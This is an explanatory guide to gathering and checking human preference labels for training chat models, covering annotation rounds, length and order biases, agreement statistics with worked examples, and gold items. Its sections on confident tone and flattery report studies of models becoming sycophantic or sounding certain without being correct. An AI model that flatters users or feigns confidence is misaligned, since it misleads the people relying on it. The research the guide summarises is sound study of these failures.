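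Llama 2 is still the best-documented example of collecting preference labels in rounds. Vendor annotators delivered 14 weekly batches in 2023, growing from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. If each comparison took 3 minutes, the last batch would have needed about 500 people working 25 hours a week. Meta used the labels to train better reward models, used those to train better chat models, and sampled new answers from the chat models. It warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly without labels on the latest chat model's answers.

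Responses also became harder to compare with each batch. As the models improved, the share of pairs that annotators called "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while the share of strong preferences fell. Meta asked for more complex prompts over time, which probably helped keep some differences visible. A small team can expect the same number of labels to teach the model less in later rounds, unless it looks for harder prompts or more informative pairs.

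Meta used a similar cycle for its character chatbots, producing 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025. Nie and colleagues report that 7 of the 8 versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long trials with real users. Violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. These results are evidence that the cycle as a whole works, but they don't show how much the fresh labels contributed, because Meta also changed other parts of the training. Engagement is also a commercial goal, and users may spend longer with a chatbot that isn't good for them.

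Answers from the current model are not always sufficient. If every sample for the cactus prompt recommends more water, annotators can only choose the least harmful version of the mistake. In one of Meta's character tasks, annotators wrote a replacement when both answers broke the character's instructions. Some of the alternatives for comparison were generated using prompts that experts had designed for rewriting answers. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) finds that the most useful kind of data changes during training, and notes that some researchers start with answers from other sources, then switch to the model's own.

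Working in rounds suits an in-house team particularly well. Lambert describes a typical vendor contract as six weeks of deliveries on a schedule fixed well in advance. If the new checkpoint is found to be faulty in week five, the developer may have to keep paying for labels on answers it no longer trusts. An in-house lead can have the annotators write prompts for a few days while the engineers fix the checkpoint.

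### Length, formatting and order

Annotators may choose an answer for reasons the guidelines don't mention, and a reward model can learn those reasons as easily as the intended ones. The most familiar of these reasons is length. Mikhailov and colleagues found that people chose the longer answer about 60% of the time. Hosking's annotators gave higher scores to longer answers until the answers became repetitive.

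These figures don't prove that people like length for its own sake, because a longer answer may be more useful. In HREF, by contrast, always choosing the shorter answer would have matched the annotators 53% of the time, and always choosing the longer one only 43%. The shorter answer did much better on questions to be answered from a supplied text, while the longer one had a small advantage in brainstorming. Training on a narrow mix of tasks could therefore teach a model the wrong length for other tasks.

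Engineers can reduce the problem before annotators see anything. Lyu and colleagues compared every answer with one from the same strong model, and used equal numbers of answers that were longer and shorter than that model's. Meta filtered its character comparisons by differences in length and in the number of emoji, so that its reward model couldn't rely on either. Engineers can treat headings, bold text and bullet points in the same way, and Lambert considers formatting and length easier to detect and correct than most biases. The filter shouldn't be too strict, though, because it will also remove some pairs in which the longer answer was actually better.

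The order of the answers can also affect preference labels. Excluding ties, PRIMEAPE's annotators preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of judgments on every criterion except safety. That is evidence of a bias towards A only if good answers were equally likely to appear in either position. Randomizing the order doesn't remove such a bias, but it stops the bias from consistently helping one kind of answer. It can't correct prefix bias, in which an answer's opening words, such as "You clearly know your plant!", have too much influence, because those words move with the answer.

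### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of confidence directly. They gave models hidden instructions to answer normally, cautiously or assertively, or in simpler or more complex language, and collected 1,500 answers. One group of crowd workers scored overall quality, another looked for errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers then checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers with a factual error were:

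| Tone | Found by crowd workers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The workers had instructions to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, so a reminder to check is evidently not enough. The researchers' error rates are rough, because each covers only about 50 to 60 answers and the people checking knew what the experiment was about. But even if the true difference were much smaller, the crowd workers would still have missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

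Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68. Better answers may naturally sound more assertive, so this alone doesn't prove a bias. When the researchers modelled which faults lowered the quality scores, refusals had the largest effect and factual errors a much smaller one. A developer that trains on overall preferences could produce a model that sounds more certain without being right more often.

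These were crowd workers judging models from 2023, and a trained team with time to check facts should do better. Teams can also use the priming effect as a safeguard by having annotators record whether each important claim is true before they give an overall verdict. For the cactus prompt, annotators would have to look up what makes a cactus turn yellow before deciding which answer they preferred.

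### Flattery

Flattery is one form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users or please them at the expense of the truth. A common explanation is that people prefer answers that agree with them, and models learn from preference labels to give such answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three public datasets. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's early collection of crowd workers' choices, Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries.

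The Meta researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept the 41,783 in which the user made a claim. An AI judge decided whether each claim was valid and scored each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit agreement). The judge's verdicts on inappropriate agreement had matched human verdicts about 92% of the time.

| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Equal | Chosen answer agreed less | Gap |
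|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

People were slightly more likely to choose the more agreeable answer, often when agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap varied widely, from +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena to +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. People who describe a quarrel to a chatbot may well prefer to hear that they were right.

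Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that labels can reward flattery, but that whether they do depends on who the annotators are, what they are judging and what instructions they have. The three datasets differ in all of these respects, so the comparison can't show which matters most. None of the labels came from an in-house team. Flattery can also have other sources. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

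If users are right in most of the prompts, a reward model may learn to reward agreement itself, even with users who are wrong. The researchers suggest recruiting more representative annotators and sampling more varied data. They also recommend checking the balance of valid and invalid claims before training, and giving more weight to cases where the model should correct the user. They did not test these remedies.

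Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, tested a similar kind of balancing. They found questions that a model answered correctly by itself but got wrong after a misleading hint, and paired the right answer with the wrong one. They trained the model to prefer the right answer when given the misleading hint, no hint, a correct hint or irrelevant text. The share of correct answers that a misleading hint overturned fell from 35.0% to 16.3% in one small model and from 31.5% to 20.6% in another. Accuracy did not fall in the other three cases.

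Training only on misleading hints worked less well. In one of the models, it sharply reduced accuracy when the hint was correct, and a batch in which every user is mistaken carries the same risk. Sun and colleagues used questions with known answers, so software could build the pairs without annotators. A quarrel between friends has no known answer, so an annotator has to decide how far the user is right before judging which reply is better. It helps if that annotator did not write the prompt.

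## Measuring agreement between annotators

Two careful annotators can read the same account of a quarrel and prefer different replies to it. Inter-annotator agreement is how often annotators who judge the same item independently give the same label. Developers rely on it because it doesn't require an answer key. But the figure depends heavily on the formula used to calculate it, and annotators can agree and still be wrong.

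### Correcting for chance

Suppose Ana and Ben, two members of an in-house team, judge the same 200 comparisons without seeing each other's choices:

| | Ben chose A | Ben chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana chose A | 90 | 20 |
| Ana chose B | 30 | 60 |

They agree on 150 of the 200 comparisons, so their raw agreement is 0.75. Some of that agreement could be due to chance, because two people choosing by coin toss would agree about half the time.

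Cohen's kappa takes this into account. Ana chose A in 55% of the comparisons and Ben in 60%. If their choices had nothing to do with each other, they would both choose A 33% of the time (0.55 × 0.60) and both choose B 18% of the time (0.45 × 0.40). Chance agreement is therefore 0.51. Kappa is the share of the distance between chance and perfect agreement that the two annotators covered:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49

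A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Researchers often call a value around 0.5 "moderate" and one above 0.8 "strong", but these names are conventions, and the acceptable level depends on the task. A kappa of 0.5 might be fine when annotators are judging jokes but alarming when they are judging drug doses.

### When one label is rare

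Ana and Ben then check 200 answers for safety problems. They both flag the same 2 answers and leave the same 180 unflagged. Ana alone flags 9 others, and Ben alone flags another 9. They agree on 182 of the 200 answers, so their raw agreement is 0.91.

Two annotators agreed on 91% of the answers. Each flagged 5.5% of the answers, so chance agreement is 0.945² + 0.055², or 0.896. Kappa is (0.91 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or only 0.13.

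Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, the estimate is 2 × π × (1 − π), where π is the average share of answers that the annotators flagged. Here the estimate is 2 × 0.055 × 0.945, or 0.104, and AC1 is 0.90.

Kappa and AC1 differ because they make different assumptions about guessing. Kappa estimates chance agreement as if annotators assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Two people who rarely flag anything would then agree on almost every answer by chance, which leaves very little room to do better. AC1 assumes that people guess only on difficult items and that a lopsided split between labels indicates that most items were easy, so its estimate of chance agreement shrinks as a label becomes rarer.

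Kappa and AC1 both describe something real, since Ana and Ben agree that most answers are fine but hardly agree about which ones aren't. Ben flagged only 2 of the 11 answers Ana flagged (18%), and he passed 180 of the 189 she didn't flag (95%). A safety team should report those two percentages and the four counts behind them, because neither kappa nor AC1 alone shows that most answers flagged by one annotator weren't flagged by the other.

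In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how models use what they remember about a person, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so their kappa was exactly 0 despite 99.5% agreement. On another question, where both labels were common, the same annotators agreed 99.25% of the time and their kappa was 0.985. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found negative values for some rare categories in their survey of annotation papers.

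Some researchers report several measures together. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of labels but had low kappas because one label dominated. The researchers also reported PABAK, a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one half when there are two labels. Ana and Ben's flags would have a PABAK of 0.82.

### Ordered scales and larger teams

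Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, whether one annotator called answer A "much better" and the other "slightly better", or they preferred opposite answers. Weighted kappa gives larger gaps a larger penalty. In the usual quadratic version, the penalty is the square of the number of steps between the two labels:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

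Suppose Ana and Ben judge the same 100 comparisons, and each chooses response A 40 times, response B 40 times and a tie 20 times. They agree on 60 comparisons. On 32, one calls a tie and the other picks a winner, and on 8 they pick opposite winners. Plain kappa is 0.38. Weighted kappa here uses a penalty of 1 when only one of them calls a tie and 4 when they pick opposite winners, so the average observed penalty is (32 × 1 + 8 × 4) / 100, or 0.64. By chance, we would expect 32 disagreements of each kind and an average penalty of 1.60, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.64 / 1.60, or 0.60.

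Weighted kappa can overstate agreement on preference labels. On a scale without ties, "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" are neighbours, so the penalty is small when one annotator picks the first and another picks the second, but the standard training loss treats the two labels as opposites. A team that trains on binary choices between A and B should also calculate agreement on those choices.

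Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible because it works with any number of annotators, with ordered or unordered labels, and when some annotators have skipped items. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the labels were paired at random. On Ana and Ben's 200 preference labels, alpha is 0.49 and AC1 is 0.51, so the choice of measure hardly matters when both labels are common. On their safety flags, alpha is 0.14, so it has the same problem with rare labels as kappa.

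| Measure | Best suited to |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Any data, as a first figure that everyone understands |
| Cohen's kappa | Two annotators, the same items, unordered labels that are all fairly common |
| Weighted kappa | Two annotators and an ordered scale |
| Fleiss' kappa | The same number of labels on every item, from three or more annotators |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Many annotators, gaps in the data, or a mix of scales |
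| Gwet's AC1 | One very common label, alongside the agreement on the rare one |

Alpha is useful when most annotators have not judged most of the items. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers judged 900 model responses, with an average of about five judgments per response. Comparing each worker with the average of the others gave an alpha of 0.32. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) had similar gaps with about 1,000 vendor annotators, but used weighted kappa instead of alpha because few annotators had judged the same items. That is not a strong reason, since alpha allows for such gaps.

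### What agreement implies about accuracy

Under certain assumptions, agreement can indicate how often annotators are right. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, each annotator finds it with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

For Ana and Ben's 75% agreement, the square root is 0.71, so p is about 0.85. The equation has a second solution, 0.15, which the agreement rate alone can't rule out, because two people who are usually wrong agree just as often as two who are usually right.

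With three annotators, a lead can also estimate how accurate each one is. For any two of them, 2 × agreement − 1 equals (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1), where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. If Ana and Ben agree 80% of the time, Ana and Cleo 75%, and Ben and Cleo 70%, solving the three equations gives an accuracy of 93% for Ana, 85% for Ben and 79% for Cleo.

The assumption of independent mistakes rarely holds, because some comparisons are harder than others. Uneven difficulty always makes the formula overestimate accuracy. If annotators always get half of the comparisons right and toss a coin on the rest, they agree 75% of the time. The formula then gives an accuracy of 85%, but they are right only 75% of the time.

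A shared bias is a bigger problem. Suppose that in a fifth of the comparisons, a confident but wrong answer fools both Ana and Ben. On the rest, each is independently right about 81% of the time. They still agree on 75% of all comparisons, but each is right on only about 64%.

Suppose a training session teaches the annotators to catch half of those confident errors, though not always the same ones. Their accuracy rises to about 74%, but their agreement falls to 65% because they used to make those mistakes together. A manager who watched only agreement would conclude that the training had failed.

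In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), a now-obsolete version of ChatGPT labeled the same texts twice. It gave the same label 91% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 97% at 0.2, while trained annotators agreed with one another 79% of the time. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean the labels are more accurate, because lowering the temperature makes a model's mistakes more consistent without giving it new knowledge. Across the tasks, the correlation between agreement and accuracy was only 0.36.

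The formula has a different meaning when there is no right answer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, define the ideal label as one that follows the population: if 70% of people prefer answer A, a perfectly attentive annotator has a 70% chance of choosing it. Two such annotators would agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), even though neither made a mistake. In the same model, a less attentive annotator's choices are closer to a coin toss, which makes taste hard to separate from carelessness. Someone who chooses A 60% of the time may be fully attentive to pairs on which people split 60 to 40, or may be judging pairs on which everyone prefers A but be attentive only a fifth of the time and guess the rest.

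### Published figures

OpenAI's early contractors worked closely with its researchers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic instead let its crowd workers largely use their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful, and selected them for writing quality rather than agreement.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) has a rare figure for an in-house team. It compares internal annotators, who had several rounds of training, with members of the public on 209 comparisons. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, used experts from the relevant occupations. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports.

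Other recent agreement figures cover varied questions. For *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), annotators judged conversations about dementia care, and for *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), they judged how persuasive arguments were. For *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, they checked whether work met specific requirements.

| Source | Who labelled | Question and scale | Agreement |
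|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | OpenAI's contractors | Better of two summaries; nine-point scale reduced to a choice, without ties | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | OpenAI's screened contractors | Ranking of several answers | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | A second, unscreened group | Ranking of several answers | 77.3% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022 | Anthropic's researchers against crowd workers | Choice between two answers | About 63% |
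| *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, 2024 | Internal annotators against external ones | Better, same or worse | 70% |
| *GDPval*, 2025 | Experts in the occupation | Blind comparison of two pieces of work | 71% |
| Lv and colleagues, 2026 | Experts with at least a master's degree | Better of two reports | 71.4%; Fleiss' kappa 0.43 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, 2026 | Three annotators per item | Three preference labels | Fleiss' kappa 0.52 |
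| *STATe-of-Thoughts*, 2026 | Participants who passed attention checks | More persuasive argument | 56.0%; alpha 0.12 |
| *MKA*, 2026 | Three raters with relevant expertise | Pass or fail on a stated requirement | 99.8%; Fleiss' kappa 0.996 |

Annotators choosing between two answers often agree a little more than 70% of the time. Agreement depends at least as much on the difficulty of the pairs as on the annotators, so similar figures don't show that all kinds of annotators are equally good. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest summaries and 80% on the easiest. On one set of summaries, the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time and the contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, so carelessness among the contractors can't have been the main cause of disagreement.

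Comparisons of research reports show the same effect. Lv and colleagues discarded the weaker reports and asked annotators to compare the two best, because a model learns little from obvious choices. In *DeepResearchGym* (2025), annotators compared reports from different systems, and their average kappa was 0.87, about twice as high as in Lv and colleagues' study. As a developer's model improves and its answers become harder to tell apart, agreement should fall even if the annotators are just as careful.

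Expertise and time don't remove disagreement either. GDPval's experts spent an average of 109 minutes grading a task for the first time. When other experts reviewed tasks on which GPT-5's work had lost to a person's, they judged the model's work better in 23% of their ratings. Agreement in MKA is nearly perfect because questions of its type, such as whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, leave little room for opinion.

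Labels can still be useful for training when agreement is poor. On the roughly 320 comparisons behind the 63% figure, a reward model trained only on the crowd workers' labels agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did. Presumably training averaged out some of the workers' individual mistakes, though it would not have removed a bias they shared. The researchers suspected that these 320 comparisons were an unrepresentative sample.

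Published figures can also be high because the developer removed disagreements before measuring agreement. In HelpSteer2, weighted kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during collection. NVIDIA and its vendor had clarified difficult cases in the guidelines, but they had also removed annotators who often disagreed with others and kept only the three most similar of up to five ratings. Dropping the items on which annotators still disagreed substantially raised kappa to 0.791. By then, they had excluded about half of all annotations. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues reported 0.890 after similar filtering.

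Filtering can produce agreement even when labels are random. If five people toss coins to choose between A and B, at least three must get the same result, so keeping the three most similar labels would always give perfect agreement. The effect was smaller for NVIDIA because its scales had more levels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, restored the discarded HelpSteer2 labels and found a weighted kappa of 0.389, though they measured agreement on preferences between answers rather than on ratings of single answers.

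Discussion also raises agreement between annotators. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on summaries they had discussed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report 93.7% agreement among the people who checked their AI judge, but warn that this figure doesn't measure independent agreement because those people had discussed conflicting cases first.

Teams should calculate agreement before any discussion or filtering, and keep the individual labels. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026) reported 69.8% agreement in its original study, but its team kept only the aggregate results and can no longer reconstruct the figure or tell how they handled ties.

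### When people disagree with themselves

Two annotators are unlikely to agree reliably if their own choices change from week to week. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an October 2026 study of chatbot memory, the ten crowd workers who repeated 75 comparisons after three days chose the same side 68% of the time overall, even though they were judging answers to their own queries.

By the accuracy formula, a person whose repeated choices match 68% of the time picks their usual favourite about 80% of the time. Two people with identical tastes and that much inconsistency would also agree only 68% of the time. Much of the disagreement between annotators might therefore come from each annotator's own inconsistency. The sample of 75 comparisons is too small to show how much, because its margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and a trained team might be more consistent.

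Clear criteria probably help annotators score consistently. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), an experienced grader used the same rubric to rescore student answers he had first scored seven years earlier. The weighted kappa between his old and new scores was 0.88, slightly above the 0.79 to 0.83 between pairs of different graders.

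Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled opinion. As evidence, they examined 44 cases in which someone had scored the same prompt and answer more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, then 50, then 100. The researchers classed 57% of the cases as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real opinion and answered because the task required it.

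They classed another 32% as "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. For example, when asked to rate a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, one person gave it 87 points the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Most of the remaining cases looked like confusion about the task. The researchers relied heavily on their own reading of the content to assign these categories, and the content is weak evidence of what an annotator was thinking.

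The wording of a prompt can affect its score as much as the occasion does. In a second dataset, people scored how harmful requests were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. For prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of the pairs of scores differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain the inconsistencies, because they persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. Averaging over many labels would not simply cancel the inconsistencies either, because the more consistent half of the annotators rated content as more harmful by an average of 13 points. Part of that gap may arise because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves.

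The researchers accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their argument applies most strongly to questions about values. Repeating a few items after several days is an inexpensive way to test whether an annotator's preferences are stable. It won't reveal that one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while another always takes it to mean "comforting", because both can be consistent.

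### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues studied disagreements in two datasets. MultiPref has four labels per comparison, from both expert and crowd annotators, and HelpSteer2 has three to five. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref's comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and recorded the likely causes, allowing more than one per comparison.

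| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |

Some disagreements arose because one annotator missed a false statement that another noticed, or because both noticed it but disagreed about how much it mattered. Others arose because the request was unclear. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one answer described the server in the first person and the other imitated its command line, and both were reasonable interpretations.

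Differences of taste were more common. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and neither length is wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. But classifying the causes of disagreement is partly a matter of judgment. When three of the researchers classified the same cases independently, their kappas were just under 0.6.

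The distinctions in Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* imply that low agreement is a fault for some annotator roles but not others. If annotators are supposed to apply a company policy, disagreement about response length means that the policy is unclear or somebody hasn't learned it. The same disagreement is evidence that users' preferences differ if the annotators are supposed to show what users like.

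An unclear question is often the easiest cause of disagreement to fix. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 61.65% of the time when they judged helpfulness and safety together, but 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. With a single question, each worker had to decide alone how to weigh safety against helpfulness.

Better instructions can't settle every disagreement, even among experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same calibrated rubric to rate 360 model responses to messages about mental health problems written by the researchers. Their intraclass correlations were only 0.09 to 0.30. This measure is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between responses, and researchers usually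 want at least 0.40. On one of the eight qualities, alpha was −0.20, which means the psychiatrists agreed less than they would have by chance.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal. Their ratings differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and consistently in one direction, which random slips would not produce. Interviews suggested that they differed because one psychiatrist put immediate safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Averaging a 1 and a 5 from people with such different priorities gives a 3, which may represent nobody's clinical judgment. A developer has to choose between these approaches or decide when each applies, even if it adds more annotators.

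A lead can often identify the cause of a disagreement by asking the annotators for their reasons. If one changes their mind after seeing a fact they missed, their original label was an error. If they read the prompt differently, the prompt or guidelines need work. If each understands the other's reasons but still disagrees, and would give the same label next week, they probably have a real difference in judgment.

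Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as decisively when annotators were split as when they agreed. The researchers also trained reward models on every annotator's label and had them predict a range of scores for each answer. These models were better at identifying comparisons on which annotators disagreed.

### How many comparisons to label twice

When annotators rate only a small sample of items in common, the estimate of their agreement is very imprecise. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from chatbots, and their weighted kappa on one quality was 0.40. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.64, so their true agreement could have been almost none or fairly good.

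For raw agreement, the approximate margin of error is 1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) / n), where a is the agreement and n the number of comparisons that two annotators have judged. Dividing it by one minus chance agreement gives a rough margin for kappa. For results like Ana and Ben's, the margins are:

| Comparisons with two labels | Raw agreement of 75% | Kappa of 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ± 12 points | ± 0.24 |
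| 100 | ± 8 points | ± 0.17 |
| 200 | ± 6 points | ± 0.12 |
| 400 | ± 4 points | ± 0.09 |
| 1,000 | ± 3 points | ± 0.05 |

A reasonable minimum is about 200 comparisons for each kind of task. With 200 a week, a lead can just about distinguish a 10-point fall in agreement from ordinary variation. Detecting smaller changes requires collecting more comparisons each week or measuring over a longer period.

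If a team of five produces 2,500 simple labels a week, giving 200 comparisons to a second annotator uses 8% of the week's labels. About 80 of each person's 500 comparisons are then shared, or 16%, which is within the 10% to 20% that OpenAI used in its summarisation project. But five people form ten pairs, and each pair shares only 20 comparisons, so its agreement rate has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. The lead can judge the team as a whole after one week but should wait about ten weeks before comparing pairs.

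The software should choose the shared comparisons at random and not reveal which they are, since annotators may take more care when they know they are being checked. Each type of task needs a separate sample, because good agreement on recipes can hide poor agreement on medical questions.

Rare labels need a different approach. Ana and Ben's 200 safety checks included only 20 answers that either of them flagged. To get 100 at that rate, they would both have to check 1,000 answers. A quicker method is to give a second annotator everything the first one flagged, mixed with a similar number of unflagged answers so that the second annotator can't guess the label. The team can then measure how often the second annotator confirms a flag. It shouldn't report the kappa from this sample as agreement on ordinary work, because flags are far more common in the sample.

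## Finding and correcting bad labels

When two annotators disagree, one of their labels may be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. It also can't reveal a mistake that the whole team makes, or one that comes from the team's own software. Teams therefore combine several checks, usually in this order:

| Check | Mainly catches | Often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification test before paid work | People who can't do the task or misread the guidelines | People who become careless later |
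| Gold items mixed into ordinary work | Guessing and ignorance of settled rules | Errors on hard or new cases |
| Repeated items, days apart | Judgments that change from day to day | Mistakes the person makes every time |
| Second labels on a random sample | One person's slips and misreadings | Mistakes the whole team shares |
| Researcher audits | Shared misunderstandings, bad guidelines, software faults | Rare problems outside the sample, and the researchers' own mistakes |
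| Timing data | Labels given too fast for anyone to have read the answers | Slow carelessness |
| Checks for chatbot text | Reasons pasted from a chatbot | A chatbot's verdict in the annotator's own words |

### Gold items

Suppose Ben gets 30 of 40 gold items right, or 75%. He is almost certainly not guessing, because someone choosing at random between two answers would do that well only about once in 900 attempts. But the 95% confidence interval for his accuracy runs from about 60% to 86%. If Cleo gets 34 right, her interval is about 71% to 93%, so the lead can't conclude that she is a better annotator than Ben. Reliably detecting a difference between 75% and 85% accuracy would take about 250 gold items each, or half a week of simple comparisons. Gold items are good for finding people who guess, but a bonus based on small differences in score would mostly reward luck.

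Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that gold items should have a nearly certain answer and look like ordinary work. If 95% of people prefer answer A, about five such items are usually enough to tell a careful annotator from one who answers at random. If only 60% prefer it, the lead needs about 150. Worse, a careful annotator in the other 40% loses a point for giving an honest opinion.

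An annotator can also fail a gold item because they noticed a fault in the guidelines. If the lead had made the headache question a gold item under version 1.0, the annotators who chose the direct answer would have failed it, even though their choice became correct under version 1.1. A lead can reduce this risk by using only items that several knowledgeable people independently labeled the same way, and by letting annotators challenge the official label. If two people in a team of five miss the same gold item, the lead should probably check the item before speaking to them.

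Liu and colleagues used a reward model to select gold items and tested them on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. The items revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual survey check, which tells people to pick a particular option. Liu and colleagues also modelled a bonus for passing the gold items. Annotators adjust their effort to the test, so extra items help less than ordinary statistics would suggest. In this model, quadrupling the number of gold items cuts the developer's loss from being unable to observe effort by only slightly more than half. On an in-house team, annotators who share a chat room will also soon recognise any gold item the lead reuses.

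Cai and Li offer a method that needs no gold items. The developer pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model. If careful people prefer the stronger model's answers 70% of the time and Ben prefers them 55% of the time, his preference is 5 points above chance, a quarter of the expected 20. He may be guessing often, or he may have had more prompts that the weaker model handles well. Cai and Li designed the method for ordinary users, whose questions the developer can't choose, but a team could apply it by mixing in some answers from an old checkpoint.

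### Attention tests in Community Alignment

Some projects want annotators' personal opinions, so they can't mark an ordinary preference as wrong. Meta faced this problem with Community Alignment, which it collected in 2025 through a vendor that hired annotators in five countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the attention tests that Meta used instead. In one, the prompt asks for an essay for a school science project. Only one of the four responses is an essay, and the others are a recipe, a joke and something about booking a cruise.

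Every annotator first completed ten training tasks, and 9.4% of the training tasks were attention tests. Meta removed anyone who failed two or more. It divided annotators into groups of 500 who shared a country and language. No group could start the main work until it had passed at least 85% of its tests. Auditors rated the annotators' written reasons as low, medium or high quality, and at least 85% had to be medium or high.

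At that rate, ten tasks included about one test per person, so the rule about failing twice can't have removed many people during training. The result for a whole group was much more precise because it was based on about 470 tests. But a group could pass with many careless members. If a fifth of its members picked one of the four responses at random and everyone else was perfect, the group would score exactly 85%.

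In the main phase, annotators gave written reasons for 28% of their choices. Meta removed people who repeatedly wrote poor reasons, pasted in text or seemed to be using AI tools. Over the whole project, it removed more than 350 people, and the finished dataset includes 3,603 annotators.

A team of five can't use a group pass mark in the same way, because one annotator's bad day could decide the result. It can easily copy the audits of written reasons, and a lead who knows the annotators can ask about a poor reason the same day. Attention tests are less useful for a team that is already supervised regularly, because an annotator can pass one by recognising a cruise advertisement and still judge two competent essays badly.

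### Audits, timing and chatbot text

Researchers can't audit every label, so they must choose which ones to check. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, a 2020 guide, advises managers to review disagreements first, then a share of the items on which annotators agreed. Agreed items can be wrong too, especially if everyone misread the same rule. But annotators wait longer for feedback this way, because managers can't start reviewing until both labels are in.

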